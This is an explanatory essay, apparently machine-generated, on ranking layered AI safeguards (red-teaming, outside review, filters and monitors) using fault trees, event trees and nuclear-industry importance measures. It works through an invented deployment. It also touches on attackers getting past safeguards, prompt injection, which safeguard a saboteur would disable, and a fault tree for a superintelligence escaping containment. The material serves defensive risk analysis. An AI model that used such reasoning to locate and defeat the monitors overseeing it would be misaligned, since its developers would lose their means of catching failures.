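# Ranking layered AI safeguards by how much each reduces serious failures

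## What is being ranked, and a worked example

Companies that build advanced AI systems protect them with several safeguards at once. Before release, a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for flaws in the system, and outside reviewers may examine it too. After release, filters screen what users type and what the system answers, and monitors watch its use for signs of trouble. Each safeguard fails some of the time. Ranking them means estimating how much each lowers the frequency of serious failures, so that a developer can tell which to strengthen, which to keep and which it could drop with little loss. "Safeguard" here means any measure a developer uses to try to prevent or stop a serious failure, before or after release.

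The most obvious reason to rank safeguards is to decide where to spend money and staff time. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts ranking risk-reduction efforts among the ordinary purposes of risk management. A ranking also helps with release decisions. Under established standards, a developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards, reassesses the risk, and releases the system only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is still too high, the developer has to choose which safeguard to improve next.

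A third use is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Some researchers want safety cases for AI to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment stays below a threshold. A reviewer with limited time would then want to start with the evidence for the safeguard whose failure would raise that probability most. This may not be the safeguard where more spending would do the most good.

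Safety engineering already ranks safeguards without numbers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of standards on safety, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because built-in properties tend to keep working, whereas guards break and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in roughly this order, starting with the training data, but doubt that the order matches effectiveness. Removing dangerous science from the training data may robustly keep that knowledge out of a model, but the same method seems to do little against a simple tendency such as toxicity. "Unlearning" trains a finished model to lose a dangerous ability, and although this resembles a built-in protection, attackers can often restore the ability with a little further training. A ranking of AI safeguards therefore has to be based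 on estimates of what each one does.

### Counting serious failures

A serious failure is an event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as a fraud above a given sum or an AI giving usable weapon instructions to someone who asked for them. Its frequency is measured per year or per use. The choice matters for a growing product, because failures per year can double while failures per use stay flat.

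Safety standards define risk by likelihood and severity together. Counting every failure above a fixed severity threshold reduces the two to one number, which makes safeguards comparable. However, a safeguard that makes failures milder doesn't lower the count unless it brings some of them below the threshold, and a failure barely above the threshold counts as much as a disaster.

Some harms have no clear count. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no shared definition of a reportable AI incident, and that harms that build up over time or across society are hard to capture in reporting schemes. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations were spread over many separate chats and contained harmful advice from the model and 1,275 mentions of suicide. Whether this counts as one serious failure or hundreds depends on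 the definition, and so does the measured performance of any filter that checks one message at a time.

In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that developers' frameworks for handling severe risks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. There is also no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Safeguards can still be ranked without an agreed tolerable frequency, but the ranking cannot show whether the system is safe enough.

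Two quantities describe how well a safeguard works. Its coverage is the share of flaws or events that it examines. Its miss probability is the chance that it fails to catch a flaw or event it was meant to catch. Reports of a filter's accuracy often give only the miss probability, which can be very misleading. For example, a filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand still stops at most half of them if half reach the model by an unfiltered route. The residual failure rate is how often serious failures still happen with all the safeguards in place.

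### Defence in depth

Stacking safeguards is called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe it as layers of independent safeguards, so that when one fails another can still prevent the harm, and they compare it to infectious disease control. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they cut infections substantially. In an AI product the layers might be a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter on the input, another on the output and a monitor over the whole exchange. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in its survey of mitigations that developers typically combine several in this way.

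Test results give them good reason to. According to an interim update to the same international review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The report describes defence in depth mainly as an answer to accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and as less useful against diffuse social effects. This is a further reason to apply the ranking only to failures that can be counted.

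The usual picture of defence in depth is James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarises it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, that open and close at random. Harm follows when all the holes happen to line up. Reason published several versions between 1990 and 2000, and the familiar last one leaves out the causal pathways that the earlier ones tried to show.

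Perneger also tested whether professionals understand the picture the same way. He surveyed people working on the quality and safety of health care, and 85 of them said they knew the model well. On average, they agreed with his reading on 15.3 of 23 statements; guessing would have averaged 11.5. When asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole, but only 32% chose adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger wrote most of the answer key, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, anyone setting a budget for safeguards has to choose between improving an existing one and adding a new one, and the picture doesn't help them choose because nobody has measured the holes.

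The assumption of randomness also fits AI poorly. A flaw in a model stays until somebody removes it, and attackers go looking for holes. Bengio and colleagues mention one initiative that collected from the public over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Holes in neighbouring slices may also line up because they share a cause, in which case the stack protects much less than the number of slices suggests.

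### Flaws before release, events in operation

Safeguards differ in what they act on. Red-teaming and third-party review act once on each flaw. If the red team finds a flaw before release and the developer repairs it, the repair prevents every failure the flaw would have caused, this year and later. If the red team misses the flaw, all of those failures pass to the next layer.

Filters and monitors act on events. A monitor gets a new chance each time someone triggers a flaw, so it may stop the first harmful event from a flaw and miss the second. Its miss probability is therefore a rate per event, whereas a red team's is a rate per flaw. If a red team misses 40% of flaws and a monitor misses 10% of harmful events, it doesn't follow that the monitor is four times as good.

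Estimating failures from flaws requires knowing how often each flaw is triggered, which can greatly change the answer. Suppose a system has twenty flaws, of which one causes 81 failures a year and the other nineteen cause one each. A red team that finds every flaw except the first has missed only 5% of the flaws, but that flaw causes 81% of the failures.

Neither kind of safeguard reduces failures by detection alone. Bengio and colleagues class red-teaming and audits as ways of analysing risk, separate from the measures that mitigate it. The distinction is fair, because a red team writes a report and the failures stop only if somebody acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as mainly supporting detection and escalation. If an alarm reaches a human reviewer after the harm has happened, it counts as a miss because it did not prevent the failure.

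The two kinds overlap a little in practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can use stored logs to find patterns that real-time detection missed. If they then fix the underlying flaw, monitoring has served some of the same purpose as red teaming.

### The evidence on effectiveness

Few real numbers are available for these quantities. Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management is limited, largely because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. Developers also vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found little research that gives explicit risk estimates for frontier AI, and some of the work that does mention measures barely explains how they were derived.

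The two reviews are most discouraging about safeguards used before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. Results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Ziosi and colleagues go further and say that red-teaming regularly misses failures before deployment. They also cite studies in which external reviewers who could see only a system's outputs detected too little of the risk. In many early audits, they add, the developer chose and paid the assessor and might have been able to veto publication of bad results. A miss probability for third-party review should therefore describe particular reviewers with a particular degree of access, since a general figure would mean very little.

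Results for safeguards in operation are better, though mixed. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they note that some attacks defeat them. They also report that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeds less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Such tests measure how a safeguard performs against the attacks the testers tried. They do not measure how many flaws the system contains or how often real users trigger them, and both numbers are needed to convert a miss probability into a count of failures.

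The Frontier Model Forum describes early efforts by some developers and outside researchers to estimate a system's residual risk against a baseline without mitigations, and then to find which inputs most affect the estimate. It also describes testing safeguards individually, which locates the weak component, and together, which can expose failures that arise between components that each work properly. The Forum's members build these systems, so its report is better evidence of what developers do than of how well those practices work.

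### The example system

Because measured values are so scarce, this worked example uses an invented system. It has 20 latent serious flaws, meaning that each goes unnoticed until some use of the system triggers it. Each flaw is triggered 5 times a year. Without safeguards, every trigger would lead to a serious failure, for a total of 100 a year.

| Input | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Latent serious flaws | 20 | flaws |
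| Triggers | 5 | events per flaw per year |
| Serious failures without safeguards | 100 | events per year |
| Red-teaming: miss probability | 40% | per flaw |
| Third-party review: miss probability | 50% | per flaw |
| Monitor: coverage | 90% | of events |
| Monitor: miss probability | 10% | per event that it sees |

The first three rows would be the hardest to fill in for a real system. No developer wants to release a dangerous system without safeguards to count the failures, so the baseline of 100 would have to be an estimate.

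The example makes several simplifications. All flaws are triggered equally often, so a given share of the flaws causes the same share of the failures. The developer repairs every flaw found before release, and the monitor stops every event it catches before harm occurs. Nobody repairs flaws during the year. The figures for red-teaming and review do not separate coverage from detection. The 40% of flaws that red-teaming misses includes both those the red team never examined and those it examined but failed to recognise, and the 50% that review misses combines the same two groups. The example does separate coverage from detection for the monitor, because 10% of events never pass through it, however well it judges the rest.

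The 40% and the 50% each describe a safeguard working alone on all 20 flaws. The table doesn't show whether the outside reviewers would do equally well on only the flaws the red team missed.

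## Building a fault tree for an AI deployment

Calculating a failure rate from the miss probabilities of three safeguards requires knowing which misses have to coincide before harm occurs. Engineers work this out with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures cause a larger one. The analyst starts with the accident, identifies what must go wrong immediately before it, and continues backwards until every branch ends in a failure whose probability someone can estimate.

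Bell Telephone first used fault tree analysis in 1962, to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman missile (Rausand, 2005). The first large-scale application came in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), when the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. The study broke a catastrophic reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities, an approach engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an early one for the Apollo programme had given an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts back from the Moon.

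### The top event and the boundaries

Each fault tree has exactly one top event, which is the accident at its root. In the worked example, the top event is a serious failure. A top event such as "the AI causes harm" would be too vague because nobody could list what must happen immediately before it.

The analyst also has to decide what belongs to the system. The nuclear regulator's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), calls this perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system. The outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is. An AI developer might include products that customers build on the model, or stolen copies running on other computers. If the analyst leaves out stolen copies, the failures they cause aren't counted, and the monitor looks more effective than it is because it can't watch those copies.

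The inner boundary determines how detailed the tree is. If the tree will be used to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at components for which data can be obtained. The example has no data on why the red team misses a flaw, so that branch stops at "the red team missed the flaw". IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls this an undeveloped event, a leaf whose causes the analyst has not pursued because data are lacking or the causes lie outside the scope.

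### Gates and minimal cut sets

Logic gates connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs. The failures of safeguards in a defence-in-depth arrangement sit under an AND gate, because harm requires all the safeguards to fail. The ways a single safeguard can fail usually sit under an OR gate.

In the example, a serious failure occurs only if some use of the system triggers a latent flaw, the red team missed that flaw, the outside reviewers missed it too, and the monitor fails to stop the event. An AND gate joins these four conditions because all of them are necessary. The monitor can fail because the event never passes through it, or because the event passes through but the monitor fails to detect it. An OR gate joins these two because either is enough.

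```
Serious failure
  AND
  |-- T: a use triggers a latent flaw        100 a year
  |-- R: the red team missed the flaw        0.40
  |-- V: the reviewers missed the flaw       0.50
  |-- The monitor does not stop the event
        OR
        |-- U: it never sees the event       0.10
        |-- M: it sees the event and misses  0.9 x 0.1 = 0.09
```

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. With multiplication standing for AND and addition for OR, the tree becomes

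serious failure = T × R × V × (U + M) = (T × R × V × U) + (T × R × V × M)

Multiplying out the bracket gives two minimal cut sets. Both contain the trigger, the red team's miss and the reviewers' miss. They differ only in whether the monitor never received the event or received it and failed to detect it. In a larger tree, this step also produces redundant combinations. For example, if A alone causes the accident, the analyst can remove "A and B".

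Cut sets are useful even before anyone has numbers. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure, and the example has none. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using cut sets to choose which paths to quantify first when there are too many to do at once.

Misplaced gates produce false cut sets. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the method with a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Their possible branches are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight to detect it, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. The example is only a sketch, but read literally, it makes amplification sufficient by itself, even though there would be nothing to amplify without the fake media. Delivery and amplification probably belong under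 their own OR gate, joined to the rest by an AND gate.

### Calculating the residual failure rate

For an AND gate with independent inputs, the probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If the inputs are not independent, the second factor has to be the probability of B given that A has occurred. For an OR gate, the probabilities add, minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

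P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

One input in the example, the trigger, is a frequency, and the others are probabilities. Multiplying one frequency by any number of probabilities gives another frequency, here in failures per year. An event cannot be both unseen and seen, so the two branches under the monitor have no overlap and simply add up to 0.19. With independent misses, the residual failure rate is

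100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.8 serious failures a year

The cut set in which the event never reached the monitor contributes 2.0 of the remaining serious failures a year, and the one in which the monitor checked the event but missed it contributes 1.8. Slightly more than half of the remaining failures therefore come from the gap in the monitor's coverage, and they would still occur if the monitor caught everything it checked.

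Large trees can have thousands of overlapping cut sets, and computing every overlap is laborious. Engineers often use the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores the overlaps. For two independent failures of 1% each, this gives 2%, while the exact figure is 1.99%. Any error overstates the risk, so the approximation is cautious for a safety estimate.

AI safeguards may miss too often for this shortcut to be accurate. An analyst who added the monitor's two 10% figures from the example would get 0.20, and a residual rate of 4.0 a year instead of 3.8. The difference comes from double-counting events that the monitor never sees and would have missed anyway. The error grows quickly as the probabilities rise. For an OR gate with two independent failures with probabilities of 40% and 50%, the approximation gives 90%, but the exact answer is 70%.

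The 3.8 failures a year is also only an average. On average, four flaws survive both red-teaming and review, and each surviving flaw causes an average of 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 failures a year. If misses are independent across flaws, there is about a 9% chance that seven or more flaws survive, which would mean an expected 6.65 or more failures a year. Treating each of the 100 triggers as an independent draw would give the right average but hide much of this variation.

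The calculation also assumes that the reviewers do as well on the flaws the red team missed as on all twenty. If the two groups have the same blind spots, 3.8 is too low.

### Running the example forwards

An event tree works in the opposite direction. It begins with an initiating event and splits at each safeguard into success and failure, so every path ends in an outcome. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. In the example, the initiating events are the 100 uses a year that would trigger one of the original twenty flaws.

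| Path | Calculation | Events a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team finds the flaw | 100 × 0.6 | 60 | prevented |
| Red team misses, reviewers find it | 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 20 | prevented |
| Both miss, monitor sees and stops the event | 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 16.2 | stopped |
| Both miss, monitor sees and misses the event | 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 1.8 | serious failure |
| Both miss, monitor never sees the event | 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 2.0 | serious failure |

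The figures in this table (60 for the red team, 20 for the reviewers and 16.2 for the monitor) can't be used to rank the safeguards, because the credit each one gets depends on the order. If the reviewers went first, they would prevent 50 and the red team 30, even though both would be exactly as effective as before.

Touzet and colleagues explain that an event tree usually lays out the sequence after the initiating event, while a fault tree supplies the failure probability of each safety system in that sequence. For instance, a miss by the monitor, which has a 10% probability, could be the top event of a smaller fault tree. An OR gate would connect it to three possible causes: the software scores a harmful event as harmless, an alarm reaches a person too late, or there is an outage. A bow-tie diagram combines the two kinds of tree around one critical event, with its causes on the left and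 its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent, with red-teaming among the barriers on the left and a planned incident response among those on the right.

### When the gates are uncertain

In the worked example, the gates depend on how the invented safeguards work. For more speculative accidents, analysts may not know which gate to draw. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In its scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity.

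The catastrophe requires all six conditions near the top of the tree, so blocking any one of them would prevent it. Superintelligence must be achievable from a seed AI, somebody must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on its goals.

Lower in the tree, Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that developers could build into the seed AI: goals that will be safe once it is superintelligent, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to further training, and any other measures. They could not tell whether an AND or an OR gate should join the failures of these measures. An AND gate would mean that any one measure is enough for safety. For example, an AI that stays open to training may not need safe goals at the start, because people can correct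 them later. An OR gate would mean that developers need all four, since safe goals are of little use if they change during self-improvement. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested running the model both ways, perhaps assigning a probability to each. They did the same for the gate that joins these built-in measures to measures people take during self-improvement.

The tree includes no probabilities, but invented ones show how much the choice of gate matters. Suppose each of the four measures fails half the time, independently of the others. The attempt to make the AI safe then fails 6% of the time under an AND gate and 94% of the time under an OR gate. The gate also changes how much an improvement helps. Perfecting one measure would eliminate the failure under the AND gate but only lower its probability from 94% to 88% under the OR gate.

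The same uncertainty can arise in an ordinary deployment. Suppose the developer in the worked example repairs a flaw only when the red team and the reviewers both report it. A flaw then survives if *either* group misses it, which has a probability of 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. The residual failure rate rises from 3.8 to 13.3 a year, even though the people and the monitor are as good as before. It therefore makes sense to find out what the developer does with each report before estimating miss probabilities to the nearest percent.

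A verbal description can leave it unclear whether a gate is meant to be AND or OR. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they say that both must fail.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Barrett and Baum thought that established methods could handle superintelligence because, like other technological risks, it involves pathways, events and conditions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that the standard methods are sufficient. An engineer assessing a power grid can draw its generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a modern neural network is hard to divide into such parts. Its decision rules are also opaque and change with further training and new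 releases, and the system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

In their adapted method, assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, what its environment allows it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace causal paths from these features to harm, working forwards and backwards. They estimate probabilities in bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise figures, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A report card brings the estimates together.

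The difficulty of dividing an AI system into parts matters less for ranking safeguards than for predicting a model's behavior. The worked example keeps the model whole and divides up what surrounds it. The red team, the reviewers and the monitor are separate, and each can at least be tested. The weak point is the figure of 100 triggers a year, which depends on the model and may change with every release. Vesely and colleagues made a similar point about hardware, that a changed design is a new system and needs its own analysis.

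The bands seem right for judging overall risk with so little data. But they are too coarse for most rankings, because two safeguards whose effects differ by a factor of two will often fall in the same band.

Jackson and colleagues agree that the classical method fits AI poorly. It relies on people identifying most failure modes in advance, whereas language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that mask their errors. They also object that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which they consider rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. The number of possible dependencies grows quickly, from ten pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten. The calculation of 3.8 a year has five inputs (the trigger frequency, two miss probabilities before release, and the monitor's coverage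 and miss probability) and treats all ten pairs as unrelated. Adding detail to the tree would make this problem worse, so there is good reason to keep trees small.

There is no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. The options include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks (which represent dependencies directly) and several other forms. The workshop's participants leaned towards using several models at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order, which they consider a good sign. Agreement on the order matters most for ranking safeguards. It is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, since two trees built on the assumption of independence may agree and both be wrong.

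### The objection from systems theory

Some safety researchers reject deriving accidents from component failures. The best known is MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who approaches safety through systems theory. On this view, accidents also arise from interactions between components that are all working as designed. Fault trees are also limited to the failures that someone thought of.

The main alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As Touzet and colleagues describe it, analysts model the system as nested control loops, in which controllers act on a process and receive feedback from it. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are controller actions that could lead to a hazard. In their AI example, an automated policy engine and a human policy team control what a language model may output. The engine approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human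 override is delayed, and a malicious user obtains instructions for making a pathogen.

A fault tree can capture this example with an AND gate over "the engine approves the request" and "the override comes too late", so the example is weak evidence that fault trees are inadequate. Other cases are harder to capture. Suppose the monitor in the worked example raises many false alarms about fraud, so the staff make it less sensitive to fraud. Meanwhile the red team, knowing that a monitor watches for fraud, spends its time on weapons. Both decisions are reasonable and nothing has broken, yet protection against fraud has weakened in two places. An analyst could enter higher miss probabilities afterwards, but nothing in the tree would have led anyone to look for the cause.

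Feedback is also difficult to model, because a fault tree has no loops and analysts have to cut any feedback loop before they can include it. Touzet and colleagues observe that an attacker learns from the first 100 failed phishing attempts before making the 101st, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Similarly, a monitor that misses 10% of events in January may miss more by June.

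Fault tree users can answer some of these criticisms. Vesely and colleagues stressed in 1981 that a system is not simply the sum of its parts, and trees can include human errors and external events as well as broken components. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that probabilistic methods have repeatedly found weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had overlooked. They say these methods also drew attention to accidents caused by several common, almost harmless events, which they consider often more dangerous than a single rare mishap. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from the foreword to a manual that promotes the method, but it does answer the charge that trees only cover isolated breakdowns.

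STPA produces a list of hazardous situations without frequencies, so a developer cannot use it alone to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the failure rate. The developer can use STPA first to look for dangerous interactions, then a fault tree to quantify those that can be expressed as combinations of events. Barrett and Baum accept that their own fault tree is wrong, as all models are, but argue that it still helps people see where the major uncertainties lie.

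These replies include the concession that a fault tree is incomplete. Jackson and colleagues write that many current AI risk models may in effect give only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. They consider such estimates useful for comparing interventions but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe. The 3.8 failures a year in the worked example likewise include only failures that arise through the paths in the tree.

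Adding a missing path to the tree can change how the safeguards compare. In the example as it stands, either a perfect red team or a perfect monitor with full coverage would bring the residual failure rate to zero. Now suppose stolen copies of the model cause another 10 serious failures a year through the same flaws. The perfect red team would still bring the rate to zero, because the stolen copies would no longer contain the flaws, but the perfect monitor would leave all 10 failures.

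## Measures of how much one safeguard matters

An importance measure quantifies how much the residual failure rate depends on one safeguard. Engineers use several such measures, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking, because some measure the effect of losing a safeguard and others measure the effect of improving it.

The common measures compare three rates of serious failure. R₀ is the current rate, which is 3.8 a year in the worked example. R⁺ is the rate if the safeguard always failed, which is the same as not having it. R⁻ is the rate if the safeguard never failed. The analyst changes only one safeguard at a time.

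### Losing a safeguard and perfecting it

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two of the measures in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study of reactor containment and other safety functions for the U.S. nuclear regulator. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the rate without the safeguard divided by the current rate. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the current rate divided by the rate if the safeguard were perfect:

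RAW = R⁺ / R₀

RRW = R₀ / R⁻

Vesely and colleagues meant RRW for choosing which features to improve and RAW for choosing which features most need maintenance.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is older and carries the names of two reliability engineers. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, give Fussell's version as the probability that, when the system has failed, at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred. In practice, analysts usually calculate the share of the current rate that would disappear if the component were perfect:

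FV = (R₀ − R⁻) / R₀

This contains the same information as RRW, since RRW = 1 / (1 − FV).

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the remaining measure in the late 1960s. Birnbaum importance is the whole distance between a useless safeguard and a perfect one:

B = R⁺ − R⁻

*Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025), a paper from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, interprets B as how often the system needs the component to prevent a failure. B is also the slope of the failure rate with respect to the safeguard's miss probability, so if that probability rises by one percentage point, the failure rate rises by a hundredth of B.

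For the monitor in the example, "perfect" means that it catches every harmful event it sees, while its coverage stays at 90%.

| | Red-teaming | Third-party review | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year without it (R⁺) | 9.5 | 7.6 | 20 |
| Failures a year if perfect (R⁻) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| RAW | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| RRW | unlimited | unlimited | 1.9 |
| FV | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Birnbaum importance, failures a year | 9.5 | 7.6 | 18 |
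| Failures prevented by perfecting it | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Failures prevented by halving its misses | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The monitor ranks last as a safeguard to improve, even though losing it would cause the most additional failures. Perfecting its detection would prevent 1.8 failures a year, less than half of what a perfect red team would prevent. It also ranks last under the more realistic goal of halving each safeguard's miss probability.

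In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) applied the measures to existing risk analyses of nuclear plants and found the same pattern. The systems, components and human actions that matter most for reducing risk are not necessarily those that matter most for keeping it under control.

### Why the monitor ranks both first and last

In the event tree, the monitor stops 16.2 harmful events a year and misses 1.8, and another 2.0 never pass through it. Removing the monitor would turn the 16.2 into failures, while improving its detection could prevent at most the 1.8 it now misses.

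There is a general relation behind these numbers. If p is a safeguard's miss probability and the safeguards fail independently, then

increase from losing it: R⁺ − R₀ = (1 − p) × B

decrease from perfecting it: R₀ − R⁻ = p × B

The monitor's 18 therefore splits into 16.2 already achieved and 1.8 still to gain. The red team's 9.5 splits into 5.7 already achieved and 3.8 still to gain. A safeguard that rarely misses matters mostly for what it already does, so a low ranking for improvement partly reflects how well it works.

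Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip proved this relation and showed that it depends on independence. They also suggested that a defender choosing upgrades would look at the decrease from perfecting a component, while a saboteur would look at the increase from breaking it. An attacker who could disable only one safeguard in the example system would pick the monitor.

When all the safeguards sit under one AND gate, a safeguard's RAW is 1 divided by its overall miss probability, because the other safeguards cancel out. That gives 1/0.4 for the red team, 1/0.5 for the reviewers, and 1/0.19 for the monitor with its coverage gap. Ranking independent layers by RAW is therefore the same as ranking them by how rarely they miss, and the developer doesn't need to estimate the number of flaws or triggers.

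Improving a safeguard therefore raises its RAW. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä discuss how organisations prioritise critical components to make them more reliable, which then changes the importance measures. In the example, halving the red team's misses raises its RAW from 2.5 to 5, even though further improvement would now prevent only half as many failures. A developer who used RAW to guide spending would keep improving the safeguards it had already improved.

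Another reason the monitor ranks last is that the example separates coverage from detection only for the monitor. Suppose the red team never examines 25% of the flaws and fails to recognise 20% of the rest, so it still misses 40% overall. Perfect recognition would then prevent about 1.4 failures a year, fewer than the 1.8 that perfect detection by the monitor would prevent. The red team would fall from joint first to last in the ranking by improvement, although its performance had not changed. Analysts should therefore define "perfect" the same way for every safeguard they compare.

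Fussell's original definition can mislead in a similar way when applied to the monitor's coverage. The coverage gap is involved in 2.0 of the 3.8 failures, or 53%. But extending coverage to every event would prevent only 1.8 failures, because the monitor would still miss a tenth of the newly covered events.

### How the nuclear industry uses the measures

American nuclear plants use importance measures to decide which equipment needs extra assurance, such as stricter testing and documentation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, drafted guidance that screens components by risk achievement worth (RAW) and Fussell-Vesely importance (FV). A component is a candidate for the safety-significant class if its FV exceeds 0.005 or its RAW exceeds a separate threshold. Engineers then test whether different assumptions would raise the scores of the remaining components, and an expert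 panel makes the final classification.

In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted this method for trial use. The NRC's rules allow plants to relax the special requirements for safety equipment that scores low, but the equipment must stay in the plant and keep working. This is a useful precedent for AI developers, who may be tempted to drop a safeguard because it scores low.

The thresholds don't transfer to AI safeguards. An FV of 0.005 means that half a percent of the risk involves the component. That is a useful cutoff when a plant has to sort a very large number of parts, but all three safeguards in the worked example have FVs at least 90 times as high.

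The cut-offs have critics even in nuclear power. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), a group of experts that advises the regulator, found that the choice of measures and thresholds was somewhat arbitrary and that their relation to the frequency of reactor accidents was unknown. It also warned that leaving out part of the risk, such as fires, distorts the scores.

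The stolen copies described earlier show how large this distortion can be. Suppose they add 10 failures a year, and that this number rises in proportion to the number of flaws that survive testing before release. The current rate is then 13.8 failures a year. Losing the monitor would raise it to 30, for a RAW of 2.2, and losing the red team would raise it to 34.5, for a RAW of 2.5. The red team now ranks first because the monitor cannot watch stolen copies.

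Another limitation, which the committee noted, is that a group of components may be important even if none of its members is. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, similarly found no simple relation between the importance of single components and that of a group. In the example, dropping red-teaming adds 5.7 failures a year and dropping review adds 3.8, but dropping both adds 15.2, well above the sum of 9.5. The rate would then be 19 failures a year, almost as high as without the monitor. A company that budgets for red-teaming and review as one item, "testing before release", will therefore rank that item close to the monitor, while a company that budgets for them separately will rank the monitor well above either.

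Some plants use Top Event Prevention Analysis, which looks for combinations of working components that are enough to prevent the accident, instead of scoring components one at a time. A developer could similarly set a maximum failure rate and list the sets of safeguards that meet it. With a limit of 10 failures a year, the monitor plus either red-teaming or review would be enough, but red-teaming and review without the monitor would leave 20. With a limit of 5, the developer would need all three.

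The standard measures also reflect only how often failures happen. The Japanese paper points out that a component may hardly change the frequency of an accident but still delay it or make it milder. It proposes separate scores for timing, frequency and consequences. A monitor that stops a fraud halfway would score well on consequences even if the loss still exceeded the threshold for a serious failure.

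Rausand writes in *System Reliability Theory* that the purpose of importance measures is to rank components coarsely, which seems like the right goal. The advisory committee preferred to calculate how each available option would change the accident frequency, and to use importance measures where this is difficult. An AI developer with a handful of safeguards can usually do the direct calculation. The measures are then mainly useful for checking whether a claim that some safeguard is "the most important" means that losing it would increase serious failures the most or that improving it would reduce them the most.

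### Sharing the credit

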